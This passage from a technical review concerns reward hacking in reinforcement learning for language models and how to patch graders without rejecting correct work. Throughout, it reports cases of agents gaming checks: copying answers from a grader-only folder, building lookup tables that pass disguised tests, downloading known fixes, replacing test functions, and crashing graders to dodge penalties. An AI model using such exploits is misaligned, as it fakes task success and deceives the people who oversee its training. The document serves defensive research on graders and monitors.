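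Zarov and colleagues describe this as displacement, which doesn't depend on false negatives. Removing the later history may not have caused the grader to reject any honest repairs. The tasks were hard, and sessions that used the remaining shortcut earned more than ten times as much reward as the others. That difference is enough to explain why the policy took the shortcut. The audit doesn't establish how many sessions switched because of the patch, since some agents may have been downloading fixes before it.

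In the same run, one patch led to a more sophisticated exploit. Agents had to write a compiler, and the grader tested it on programs that the agents could see. To catch compilers that only stored the expected outputs, the grader also used copies of the programs with superficial changes. One agent built a table of stored outputs that ignored those changes. It scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289. Deeper changes to the programs raised the table's failure rate from 0% to 98.6%. An honest compiler should handle both kinds of change, so the deeper changes could catch the exploit without penalizing correct work.

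### How much of the blame belongs to strictness

Agents take shortcuts even when honest work can succeed. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and seven agents took them at rates from 20.8% to 76.1%. The rate was only 16.3% on a classification task whose data contained no signal, where honest work could presumably achieve very little. If agents cheated mainly because honest work couldn't succeed, that task should have had one of the highest rates.

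The availability of exploits explains much of the apparent difference between these results. Egashira and colleagues' false negatives led only to adaptation because their grader had no exploit available. Wu and Tang's models had already tried an available exploit, and they returned to it sooner when fewer correct attempts counted. The evidence therefore supports the fairly narrow causal claim that rejecting correct work can strengthen an exploit that the policy already produces and the grader still accepts. No study has shown that strictness alone leads a policy to an exploit it would not otherwise have found.

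A direct test would start several runs from the same checkpoint with the same exploit left open, give each run a patch that rejects a different share of correct work, and compare how quickly the exploit spreads. Some runs would also need to include a harmless way to satisfy the patch, because a real policy can either adapt to the patch or use the exploit.

In the meantime, developers can check for missed exploits after a patch by reading accepted attempts, starting with tasks whose pass rate has fallen sharply. A missed exploit has the most influence on those tasks because few other attempts share the positive advantage.

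## Deciding whether a stricter grader is worth its cost

A patch that rejects some correct work may still be worth having if the exploit it blocks would do more harm. The developer has to weigh the learning signal lost to false negatives against the behaviour that false positives reinforce. This is difficult because false positives vary so much in their effect on the policy. A wrong program that passes one problem's tests may change almost nothing, while a trick that works on every problem can come to dominate the policy's behaviour.

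### False positives and false negatives at the same J

Rad and colleagues' policy solved 16.0% of new problems after training with a strict grader that rejected 70% of correct programs. It solved 14.6% after training with a lenient grader that had the same J of 0.3 but accepted every correct program and 70% of incorrect ones. The 1.4-point difference is about eight of the 594 validation problems, so it is modest evidence for strictness, even averaged over five runs.

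Rad and colleagues link this result to their theory of late training, but that theory suggests the opposite. It predicts that, over training time t, the share of incorrect responses eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives but only 1/t with them.

Their equation explains the result better when applied to early training. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when the grader accepts very few or very many responses. At the policy's initial success rate of 12.8%, the strict grader accepts 3.8% of all responses and the lenient one 73.8%. In groups of eight, the expected difference in advantage between a correct and an incorrect response is about 25% larger with the strict grader. The two graders give equally strong signals at a success rate of 50%, and the lenient one gives a stronger signal above that.

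If this is right, a developer choosing between two graders with equal J should prefer the stricter one on problems the policy usually fails and the more lenient one on problems it usually solves. That might explain a result that seems to contradict Rad and colleagues. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and found that false negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives did. Generating more rollouts per problem didn't close the gap. The equation would predict the greater harm from false negatives if the models solved more than half of the problems for most of the run, which is plausible on such an easy set.

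### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Both experiments used random errors, which a policy can't learn to cause. Exploits are different, and the case for strictness rests mainly on them.

Egashira and colleagues also trained models with graders whose false positives depended on a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that rewarding wrong answers containing "python" drove accuracy down to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Preventing the collapse required a perfect grader on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

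Measuring J before training gives little warning of this. If few early responses contain the trigger, the false positive rate starts low and J starts high, but J falls as the policy learns the trigger. Egashira and colleagues conclude that neither J nor the overall error rate predicts whether training will be delayed, level off or collapse.

Whether a policy finds an exploit depends partly on luck. Gupta and Joshi report that 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed in the *AdvJudge-Zero* experiments, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. Hardening the judge prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. A patch like this makes little difference in runs that wouldn't have found the exploit, but it prevents collapse in those that would.

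Learned exploits may also affect behaviour outside the training tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) cites an experiment in which Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of harmless reward hacking. The models then exploited new kinds of grader and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated situations. They had learned by imitating written examples rather than through reinforcement learning, but in Jose and Stastny's GRPO runs, models that had learned coding exploits also behaved worse elsewhere. More training can often make up for a delay caused by false negatives, but there is less reason to expect it to undo a change like this.

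### When leaky tests did little harm

The best evidence against giving up much for a stricter grader comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang fixed the main comparison and its success criterion in advance, then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, and five used about 105 automatically generated tests per task instead. Each run lasted 400 steps.

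Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the stricter ones, but the resulting policies performed almost equally well. On 292 held-out tasks, the policies trained with the stricter tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. Zhang had decided beforehand to treat a gap below 1.5 points as negligible. The held-out tasks used the stricter kind of test, which should have favoured the policies trained on it.

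Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the stricter ones, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Many of the others had failed because of a faulty test, an invalid input or a time limit. The stricter tests therefore removed false positives but added false negatives, and the 0.20 points is the net effect of both. The result doesn't show that false positives are harmless by themselves, but it does give the net effect, which someone choosing between two graders needs to know.

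Zhang argues that the effect was small because training selected mistakes the model was already making. The untrained models wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and the share of rewarded programs that were false positives didn't grow during training, even when Zhang doubled the number of steps. Each mistake also earned a reward only on its own task, so the policy had no general trick to learn, such as editing the tests.

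The models were small and the runs short, so a larger model might learn more from leaky tests. Still, the experiment suggests that a patch's value depends on the kind of false positive it removes. If the old grader was accepting honest attempts that had bugs, a developer has little reason to tolerate many false negatives to keep them out. If it was accepting a technique that works on many tasks, Zhang's result doesn't show that leaving the grader unpatched is safe.

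### Choosing by precision or by J

Gupta and Joshi list an open disagreement about which graders to prefer. They report that Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye recommend putting precision (the share of accepted responses that are correct) first, and that Rad and colleagues recommend maximising J.

Developers who choose a grader by precision alone can end up with one that rejects most correct attempts. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, tested language models as graders on 1,409 recorded attempts at computer and phone tasks, about half of them successful. With one grading method, GPT-5 had a precision of 89.3% but accepted only 9.6% of the successful attempts. With another, Qwen3-VL-235B had a slightly lower precision of 85.5% but accepted 70.9%. Their J values work out to about 0.08 for GPT-5 and 0.59 for Qwen3-VL-235B.

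Li and colleagues recommend giving up a few correct attempts for higher precision only once a grader accepts most of them. They argue that this improves the updates because false positives reinforce wrong behaviour. Precision also depends on how good the policy is. A grader that accepts 90% of correct responses and 10% of incorrect ones has a J of 0.8 at any success rate, but its precision is 90% if half of the responses are correct and only 32% if one in twenty is.

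The experiments behind the precision-first advice can't settle the matter, as the current version of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* acknowledges. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP with 25 combinations of false negative and false positive rates. For each group of responses, one random draw decided whether to reject all the correct ones, and another decided whether to accept all the incorrect ones. If a is the false negative rate and b the false positive rate, there are three possible effects on the group's advantages:

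| What happens | Effect on the advantages | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither error | Unchanged | (1 − a)(1 − b) |
| Both errors | Reversed | ab |
| Exactly one error | All zero | a + b − 2ab |

Swapping the two error rates, a and b, leaves every probability the same, so apart from a small penalty for bad formatting, the policy gets the same mix of signals whichever error is more common. The scores fit this, since neither error was consistently worse. With error rates of 50% and 5%, the policy scored higher when false negatives were more common (0.896 versus 0.878), but with 50% and 15%, it scored higher when false positives were more common (0.886 versus 0.860). Each setting had essentially one run, so both differences may be due to chance.

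Plesner and colleagues also used two language models as graders. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 when the grader ran the real tests. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one had lower precision. It also had a lower J, because it accepted a similar share of correct programs and more of the incorrect ones. Choosing by either precision or J would therefore have meant picking the larger judge, so this result doesn't favour one rule over the other.

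J is the better starting point for errors the policy can't learn to trigger, though hard problems favor a somewhat stricter grader. For an exploit, neither number is enough if the developer measured both on responses from before the policy learned the exploit.

### Patches that cost little or nothing

Some patches block an exploit without creating false negatives, so there is nothing to trade off. Thaman tested 13 models on tasks, such as extracting certain records from a 50-megabyte log, where shortcuts were available. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a folder meant only for the grader and copied the answers from it. Thaman removed the folder from the agent's environment, and the same agent then solved the task honestly.

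Across the benchmark, changes like this cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. No honest solution needed the folder. Thaman's grader also checked correctness by recomputing the answer outside the agent's reach, so removing the folder couldn't make the grader reject a correct answer. The experiment involved no training, and the result probably doesn't carry over to patches that change the test of correctness.

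Liu and colleagues did change that test, and as described earlier, the policy trained with their strengthened tests did better than the one trained with the originals. Their training program stopped using a task once all eight attempts at it had passed. By step 250, it had retired 40.9% of the tasks with the original tests and 29.0% with the new ones. Liu and colleagues take the difference as an estimate of how many tasks the policy trained with the original tests only appeared to have mastered. Some of the difference could also come from the new tests rejecting correct patches.

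Retirement may help explain why stricter tests helped in Liu and colleagues' experiments but not in Zhang's. When weak tests pass eight attempts that include wrong ones, the program drops a task the policy could still learn from. Liu and colleagues also started with worse tasks, having chosen ones where a plausible wrong patch earned full reward, while 77 of the 250 tasks in Zhang's experiment showed a leak. Most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons rest on a single run, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

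### A decision with published rates

Zhong and colleagues published honest pass rates and attack success rates before and after hardening, which is enough for a rough decision. The figures below are for Gemini 3.1 Pro attacking without hints.

| Grader | Honest pass rate | Attack success rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, original | 98% | 76% | 22 |
| KernelBench, raw patches | 0% | 0% | 0 |
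| KernelBench, relaxed patches | 98% | 0% | 98 |
| Terminal-Bench, original | 76.1% | 39.2% | 36.9 |
| Terminal-Bench, patched | 65.2% | 16.7% | 48.5 |

On KernelBench, the grader provided no learning signal with the raw patches, while the relaxed patches blocked every attack with no measured downside, so the relaxed patches are clearly better. On Terminal-Bench, the patches improved the difference by 11.6 points even though they lowered the honest pass rate by 10.9 points.

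The Terminal-Bench gain depends on the attacker. Zhong and colleagues also gave Gemini hints from published exploits, and those attacks succeeded 50% of the time before hardening and 39% after. With these figures, the difference is about 26 points both before and after the patches. The patches blocked the attacks a model would think of by itself, which matter most in training, but against a better-informed attacker the gain was no larger than the loss.

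The difference resembles J but isn't the same, partly because the honest pass rate includes the solver's own failures. Suppose a solver is right 80% of the time and the grader accepts 95% of its correct work and none of its mistakes. The honest pass rate is then 76%, although the false negative rate is only 5%. The solver's own failures are roughly the same before and after a patch, so they distort a comparison less than a single figure. The attack success rate also differs from a false positive rate, because it counts only deliberate attacks, which the policy may hardly ever attempt, and not honest mistakes.

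With rewards of 0 or 1, the difference is how much more reward an honest attempt earns on average than an attack. Updates on average favour honest work when it is positive and the exploit when it is negative. Honest work was ahead on Terminal-Bench even before hardening, but only for a strong model. A weaker policy that passes honestly 30% of the time and attacks as successfully as Gemini would start with a difference of −9 points. If it loses the same proportion of its honest passes to the patches as Gemini did, its honest pass rate drops to about 26% and its attack success rate to 17%. The difference becomes +9, so training now favours honest work on average instead of the exploit.

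The same calculation should be done separately for each task, because an average of 48.5 can include tasks where the exploit still earns more than honest work. The attack success rate can also rise during training, as it did in Wu and Tang's experiment.

On KernelBench, the reward is the measured speed-up, so its size matters too. Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it reported a speed-up of at least 12. If seven honest programs in a group score 1 and one exploit scores 12, the exploit gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest program gets −0.38. The original grader would therefore have strongly favoured the exploit, despite a difference of +22 points in pass rates.

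### How often the policy attacks

If the policy rarely attempts an exploit, a patch risks rejecting honest work on nearly every task and blocks few exploits. The next table applies the Terminal-Bench rates to 1,000 attempts. It treats every newly rejected honest attempt as correct, which overstates the patch's harm if some contained mistakes. The last column shows how many times more harmful rewarding an exploit would have to be than rejecting a correct attempt for the patch to break even.

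| Share of attempts that attack | Honest attempts newly rejected | Exploits newly rejected | Harm ratio needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 | 2 | 48 |
| 5% | 104 | 11 | 9 |
| 14% | 94 | 32 | 3 |
| 33% | 73 | 74 | 1 |
| 50% | 55 | 113 | 0.5 |

Published attack rates cover most of this range. The 13 models Thaman tested were not told to cheat, and they used exploits in 0% to 13.9% of runs. The highest rate was for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and initial training, used exploits in 0.6% of runs. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones. When Liu and colleagues left the project history and the network accessible on SWE-bench Pro, Qwen3.8-27B used the known fix or the hidden tests in 19 of 60 attempts (32%).

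No one has measured the harm ratio directly, and it must differ widely between errors. Zhang's experiment suggests a low ratio for unintentional bugs that pass weak tests, and the "python" trigger suggests a very high one for a trick that works everywhere. A developer can also start with a ratio from the table, such as 9, and ask whether it is plausible for the exploit in question.

The current share of attacks can be misleading because training may increase it, as it did for Wu and Tang's models. If an exploit works across tasks and earns more than honest work, the developer should use the share that attacks might reach if the exploit is left unpatched. The current share is a reasonable guide for an exploit that works on a single task or earns less than honest work.

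### Keeping, narrowing or reverting the patch

A developer can keep a patch if they check a large enough sample of the honest work it newly rejects and find that the work is wrong. Keeping a patch is also reasonable if the policy can easily avoid its false negatives, as with a format rule that the prompt states and the model can follow. If a general exploit is already spreading, the developer can leave a patch in place while improving it, provided the correct work it rejects is spread thinly across many tasks.

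Most patches that reject correct work should be narrowed, since that may remove the trade-off, as it did on KernelBench. Before accepting a trade-off, it makes sense to check whether the correct work and the exploit share the property that the patch forbids.

A patch can also cover fewer tasks. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. This check takes little compute, and it predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward false positives (rank correlation 0.80). Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of those false positives. Leaving the other test suites unchanged would avoid new false negatives on their tasks.

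Reverting to the old grader is better when most of its errors did not come from exploitation, or when the policy shows no sign of using the exploit and the patch rejects a lot of correct work. The developer should then keep watching for the exploit, because the decision depends on it staying rare.

If the patch rejects all correct work on a task and the policy is already using the exploit there, neither grader is fit for training and the task should be removed from the run. Removing it does little harm when there are tasks to spare. Liu and colleagues trained one policy on 7,500 tasks that had passed their audit, some with rewritten descriptions, and another on 7,500 that had failed it, mostly because their tests were too loose or too strict. The first policy did better on SWE-bench Verified at all five checkpoints they compared.

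## Loosening a grader without reopening the exploit

When a grader rule wrongly rejects work, a developer can change the rule, or keep it and limit the damage from the wrong rejections. Changing the rule is better where possible, because the other repairs add a new source of error or rely on an estimate of how many rejections were wrong. The table lists four repairs in the order it makes sense to try them.

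| Repair | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the check to what the exploit does wrong | Someone has to work out what that is | Correct work and the exploit share the forbidden property |
| Recheck rejected responses with a second grader | Extra computation | The second grader accepts the exploit |
| Treat unclear results as missing | Lost attempts | The policy can cause the unclear result |
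| Correct the update for a known false negative rate | Repeated estimates of the rate | Errors concentrate on particular problems |

### Narrowing the check

On KernelBench, one narrow edit restored the legitimate programs and still stopped every attack. A similar repair appears in *iCoder-27B* (2026), a project in which an AI agent ran much of a coding model's development. The original grader rewarded a program for graphics processors if its output was correct and it contained a kernel, a routine written for the processor. Some responses included a trivial kernel but left the main computation to the reference library. Others used a kernel that only copied its input.

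The agent added checks that gave such programs a reward of 0, but the check against using the library also rejected valid programs with real speed-ups. KernelBench lets a solution replace some operations and leave the rest to the library, while other tasks in the training set require the new kernel to do all the computation. The agent therefore kept this check only for those other tasks.

The narrower rule may still be exploitable. A correct KernelBench program earns 0.5 even if it's no faster than the reference, so a program that delegates nearly everything and adds a small genuine kernel might still earn 0.5. The remaining checks confirm that a kernel ran and did more than copy data, but they don't measure how much of the work it did.

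Fresh test inputs can often replace a ban on a coding style. In the Avalon-M1 run, for example, the agent's compiler looked up stored outputs. Banning large tables would have been a poor patch, because legitimate compilers use tables too. Zarov and colleagues regard generating new test programs for each build as the complete fix. The agent can't have stored the output of a program that didn't exist yet, but a working compiler should handle it. This requires a trustworthy way to compute the expected outputs. If a language model has to predict them, its errors can create new false negatives.

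Sometimes a change in scoring removes the need for a ban. In another Avalon-M1 task, agents wrote a graphics driver, and 93% of the visible tests for compiling shaders (small graphics programs) expected the compilation to fail. The three best submissions scored 0.71 to 0.76, and about 80% of those scores came from a function that always reported failure. The best honest driver scored 0.37. Zarov and colleagues fixed most problems of this type by giving credit only for doing better than chance, in some cases using J.

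Suppose 7 of 100 shaders are valid. A driver that rejects everything gets 93 verdicts right, while an honest driver that compiles 5 of the valid shaders and rejects 80 of the invalid ones gets 85. Under J, the first driver scores 0 and the honest one scores 5/7 − 13/93 = 0.57. This scoring excludes no honest program, but each valid shader now counts for a seventh of the possible score, so one faulty test among those seven would lower a correct driver's score by 14% instead of 1%.

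Network blocks can be narrowed in the same way. Zarov and colleagues' system checks the address and type of each request, so an agent can download libraries but not the repository that contains the fix. The rules also have to cover indirect routes. For tasks written in Go, the public package service also supplies later versions of the task's own code, so the system denies the paths to those versions, and to copies under other owners, before it allows the rest. An audit mode logs the requests a rule would deny but lets them through, so a developer can count how many legitimate requests the rule would block before enforcing it.

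Some broad bans have to stay. When agents must build a system from scratch in Rust, Zarov and colleagues forbid "unsafe" code, which bypasses some of Rust's protections. Legitimate programs can use it too, but without the ban, a submission could start another program in a way that the other checks can't detect. A ban like this should do less harm if the instructions state it and the policy can reasonably do the task without the forbidden feature.

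### Sending rejections to a second grader

Correct answers sometimes take too many forms for any rule to list. A second grader can then recheck only what the rule rejects, as Xu and colleagues' TinyV and the hybrid grader of Huang and colleagues do. Let a be the share of wrongly rejected responses that it recovers, and b the share of rightly rejected responses that it accepts by mistake. The combined grader then has these error rates:

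new false negative rate = FNR × (1 − a)

new false positive rate = FPR + (1 − FPR) × b

J improves only if FNR × a is larger than (1 − FPR) × b. Since the false negative rate is usually small, b has to be small too. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones. If the language model rechecked the answers the rule-based grader rejected, and made errors at the same rates, false negatives would fall from 10.4% to 1.7%, but false positives would rise from 0 to 33.6%, and J would drop from 0.90 to 0.65. To improve J, the language model would have to accept fewer than 8.7% of incorrect answers.

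The danger is more direct for an exploit. If a patch rejects every instance of the exploit and the second grader accepts 40% of them, the attack success rate rises from zero to 40%, and the policy can learn which versions the second grader accepts. The fine-tuned judge in Huang and colleagues' hybrid grader came to reward nearly empty responses in this way.

A developer can reduce this risk by sending the second grader only rejections that concern format or equivalence. A rejection for tampering with the tests should be final. Showing the second grader only the extracted answer, as TinyV does, also helps because the rest of the response then can't influence the grader.

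A more accurate second grader doesn't guarantee a much better policy. Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify as the reward improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points, even though xVerify classifies answers far more accurately.

### Treating unclear results as missing

Sometimes the grader never reaches a verdict, for example because a simulator crashed. A reward of 0 then penalises an attempt that was never judged. For hardware designs, *iCoder-27B* uses three outcomes. The reward is 1 if the test program explicitly confirms that the design works and 0 if it finds that the design fails. If there is still no verdict after a retry, the grader returns −1 only as a marker, and the training program leaves the attempt out of the group's mean and standard deviation and out of the update.

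The next table compares ways of handling a group with three correct attempts, three incorrect ones and two without a verdict.

| Treatment of the two attempts without a verdict | Each correct attempt | Each incorrect attempt | Each attempt without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Reward of −1 | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
| Reward equal to the mean of the others | +1.15 | −1.15 | 0 |
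| Left out of the update, but counted as 0 in the group's statistics | +1.29 | −0.77 | no effect |
| Left out completely | +1.00 | −1.00 | no effect |

Filling in the mean shrinks the standard deviation, which exaggerates the other advantages. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a paper on research agents, uses a version of the fourth row for attempts that hit a length or turn limit, but gives them a small negative reward instead of 0. In the table's example, the remaining advantages add up to about +1.5 instead of 0, so the update raises the probability of the correct attempts more than it lowers the probability of the incorrect ones.

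Leaving an attempt out completely gives the other six the same advantages as if it had never run. The attempt is wasted, and a group with fewer than two verdicts contributes nothing.

Rerunning the grader can save an attempt, but it should happen only when the grader returned no verdict. If a grader accepts an incorrect program 10% of the time at random, regrading every rejected program up to twice would raise that to 27%.

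Leaving attempts out also creates a selection bias, because the attempts that get a verdict may differ from those that don't. If the correct solutions to a task use a lot of memory and usually crash the grader, only methods that use less memory earn credit. An agent could also escape a bad grade by causing a failure, as mentioned earlier. In the table, an incorrect attempt would avoid its −1.00 if it crashed the grader. *iCoder-27B* limits this risk by retrying and masking only a fixed list of system failures. Any other crash counts against the response.

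Time and length limits are a difficult case because the policy partly controls whether it reaches them. The developers of DeepSWE, an earlier agent, had recommended masking attempts that hit a limit. *SWE-Master* (2026), a paper on another software-repair agent, reports that masking made the reward fall steadily until training collapsed, while a run with a differently designed reward kept improving. *SWE-Master* attributes the conflict to different starting models and harder tasks. Another possible reason is that masking removed the penalty for never finishing. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that masking helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long. Grading whatever the agent has produced at the limit, as Dan and colleagues did, avoids having to choose whether to mask.

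### Safeguards that misfire

A security check that fires by mistake can wrongly give an honest session a score of zero. Zarov and colleagues adopted several design rules that limit the damage from one false alarm.

Checks that run while a submission executes record a flag but don't change the reward, so an exploit that only these checks notice can keep getting rewarded until someone acts on the flag. Zarov and colleagues can accept this because, before running the program, they verify the most important properties, such as whether the agent wrote it from scratch.

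When a check blocks a submission, the grader can re-evaluate the block later. One check compares the tools and graded files with a record from the start of the session. It measures them again before blocking and makes a new decision on every call, so one bad reading doesn't block the rest of the session. It also repeats the comparison after grading and before giving credit, which makes it harder for an agent to pass the check and then swap a file.

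If the isolated environment around a submission fails, the grader still grades the submission, since an agent could have broken the isolation on purpose, and records the failure in the result. Recording it matters because, before the fix, the isolation in one group of tasks had never worked, and the grader silently ran submissions with full access to the file system. Zarov and colleagues found this out because one agent's database server, supposedly written in Rust, actually started a Python server.

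### Penalising or dropping flagged attempts

An exploit monitor will sometimes flag honest work. One set of experiments compared penalising flagged attempts with dropping them from the update. The policy, Qwen3-4B, could pass LeetCode problems by replacing the function that ran the tests. Without a monitor, it did so on about 79% of held-out problems after 200 training steps.

When the monitor was always right, penalising flagged attempts and dropping them both worked, with exploit rates of about 0% and 0.9% respectively. With less accurate monitors, penalties blocked the exploit more reliably. The exploit spread to more than 20% of attempts in four of the runs that dropped flagged attempts and in one of the runs that penalised them. However, dropping did less harm to honest work. At the same monitor accuracy, policies trained with dropping scored 2.3 points higher on the coding problems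 than policies trained with penalties (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3).

The selection bias described above may explain part of this. A dropped exploit has no direct effect on the policy, while an honest failure in a mixed group gets a negative advantage. Dropping exploits also shrinks the batch. In one run, the monitor removed more than half the attempts, and the few exploits it missed had a large influence on what remained.

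A penalty can also be too small. In these experiments, a correctly formatted response earned 0.5, and passing the tests added 3. When the monitor caught 90% of exploits and cancelled the 3 points, an exploit still earned 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. Deducting 4 points would lower the exploit's average to −0.1, but a correct solution flagged by mistake would then lose 4 points instead of 3.

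Penalties therefore seem better against a spreading exploit if the monitor rarely flags honest work. If false alarms are common, dropping flagged work does less harm, provided someone keeps checking how many exploits the monitor misses. The comparison of four runs with one is weak evidence because each setting had only three runs, all with the same small model and the same exploit.

### Correcting the update for a known error rate

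If a developer can't repair the grader, the training program can try to correct for its errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces each reward with (reward − FPR)/J, which on average equals the reward from a perfect grader. It requires both error rates, and it magnifies noise when J is small. With a false positive rate of 10% and a J of 0.1, an accepted response gets 9 and a rejected one gets −1.

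The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It works like this:

1. The rule-based grader checks all the responses. Suppose it accepts 400 and rejects 600.
2. A small language model rechecks about 10% of the rejections. Suppose it finds that 10 of 60 were correct.
3. Scaling up gives an estimated 100 false negatives. If all the accepted responses were correct, the false negative rate is 100/500, or 20%.
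4. Each accepted response gets a weight equal to the false negative rate, +0.2, and each rejected response gets that rate minus 1, or −0.8.
5. The training program uses these weights in the update and refreshes the estimate as training continues.

If errors are random, the average weights are

- for a correct response: (1 − FNR) × FNR + FNR × (FNR − 1) = 0
- for an incorrect response: FPR × FNR + (1 − FPR) × (FNR − 1) = −J

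Correct responses are neutral on average, and incorrect ones become less likely. The false positive rate affects only how much less likely they become, so nobody has to estimate it. The second model's verdicts are never used as rewards, so the policy can't get reward directly by fooling that model, but the model's mistakes do distort the estimate.

The two weights differ by exactly 1, as the original rewards do, so GRPO's normalisation would turn them back into the ordinary advantages. Gupta and Joshi note that the correction has to come after normalisation. The correction also can't identify which rejections were wrong. Training on uncorrected rewards with random errors already moves the model in the right direction on average, so any benefit presumably comes from changing the balance between encouraging accepted responses and discouraging rejected ones.

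The forward correction produced the rise from 20.4 to 31.2 mentioned earlier, in an experiment where false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real graders, Cai and colleagues' corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) estimated the error rates of existing reward models from data and gained up to 6.7 points on maths and 1.5 on code. In their tests with artificial noise, a corrected Llama-3.2-1B beat the version trained on perfect rewards, so some of the benefit may not come from repairing errors.

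The forward correction failed when the errors followed the model's own mistakes. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) collected seemingly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, removed the 16.4% that turned out to be correct, and used the rest as reference answers. They then trained the same model with half of the references wrong. Even when given the true error rates, the forward correction did only about as well as plain GRPO, as did four other modified algorithms. All five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct references.

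Suppose the correction assumes a false negative rate of 50%. On a problem with a wrong reference, a correct answer always gets a weight of −0.5, and the wrong answer that matches the reference always gets +0.5. The model already tends to give that wrong answer, so training reinforces it often.

Zhu and Kang found the same weakness with human errors. They fixed 372 of 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries. Policies trained on the original examples with the forward correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than those trained on the fixed examples. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the forward correction did worse than plain GRPO.

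A too-strict patch is a less severe case because it doesn't reward one particular wrong answer, but its errors also depend on the problem and the method. If it rejects every attempt at a problem, correct and incorrect attempts all get the same weight, and a better estimate of the error rate can't separate them. Gupta and Joshi also point out that nobody has tested either correction against an exploit that the policy can learn. The forward correction is therefore a last resort for false negatives that are spread across problems and that no one can remove from the grader.

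### Retesting the loosened grader

The developer should run these tests on the complete grader, including any second grader and the rules for missing verdicts.

1. **The old exploit.** Replay the stored attempts that used it. None should earn the reward that the patch was meant to block.
2. **Its variants.** Change the names, layout and method of the exploit, and let an attacker who has read the new grader try to get past it. Include empty output, constant answers and attempts to crash the grader. Zarov and colleagues keep permanent tests which check that trivial submissions score about zero.
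3. **The recovered honest solutions.** Confirm that the correct work the patch had rejected now passes, and add it to the stored set for future patches. Hold some of these solutions back while writing the looser rule, because a rule written around known examples may still reject similar work.
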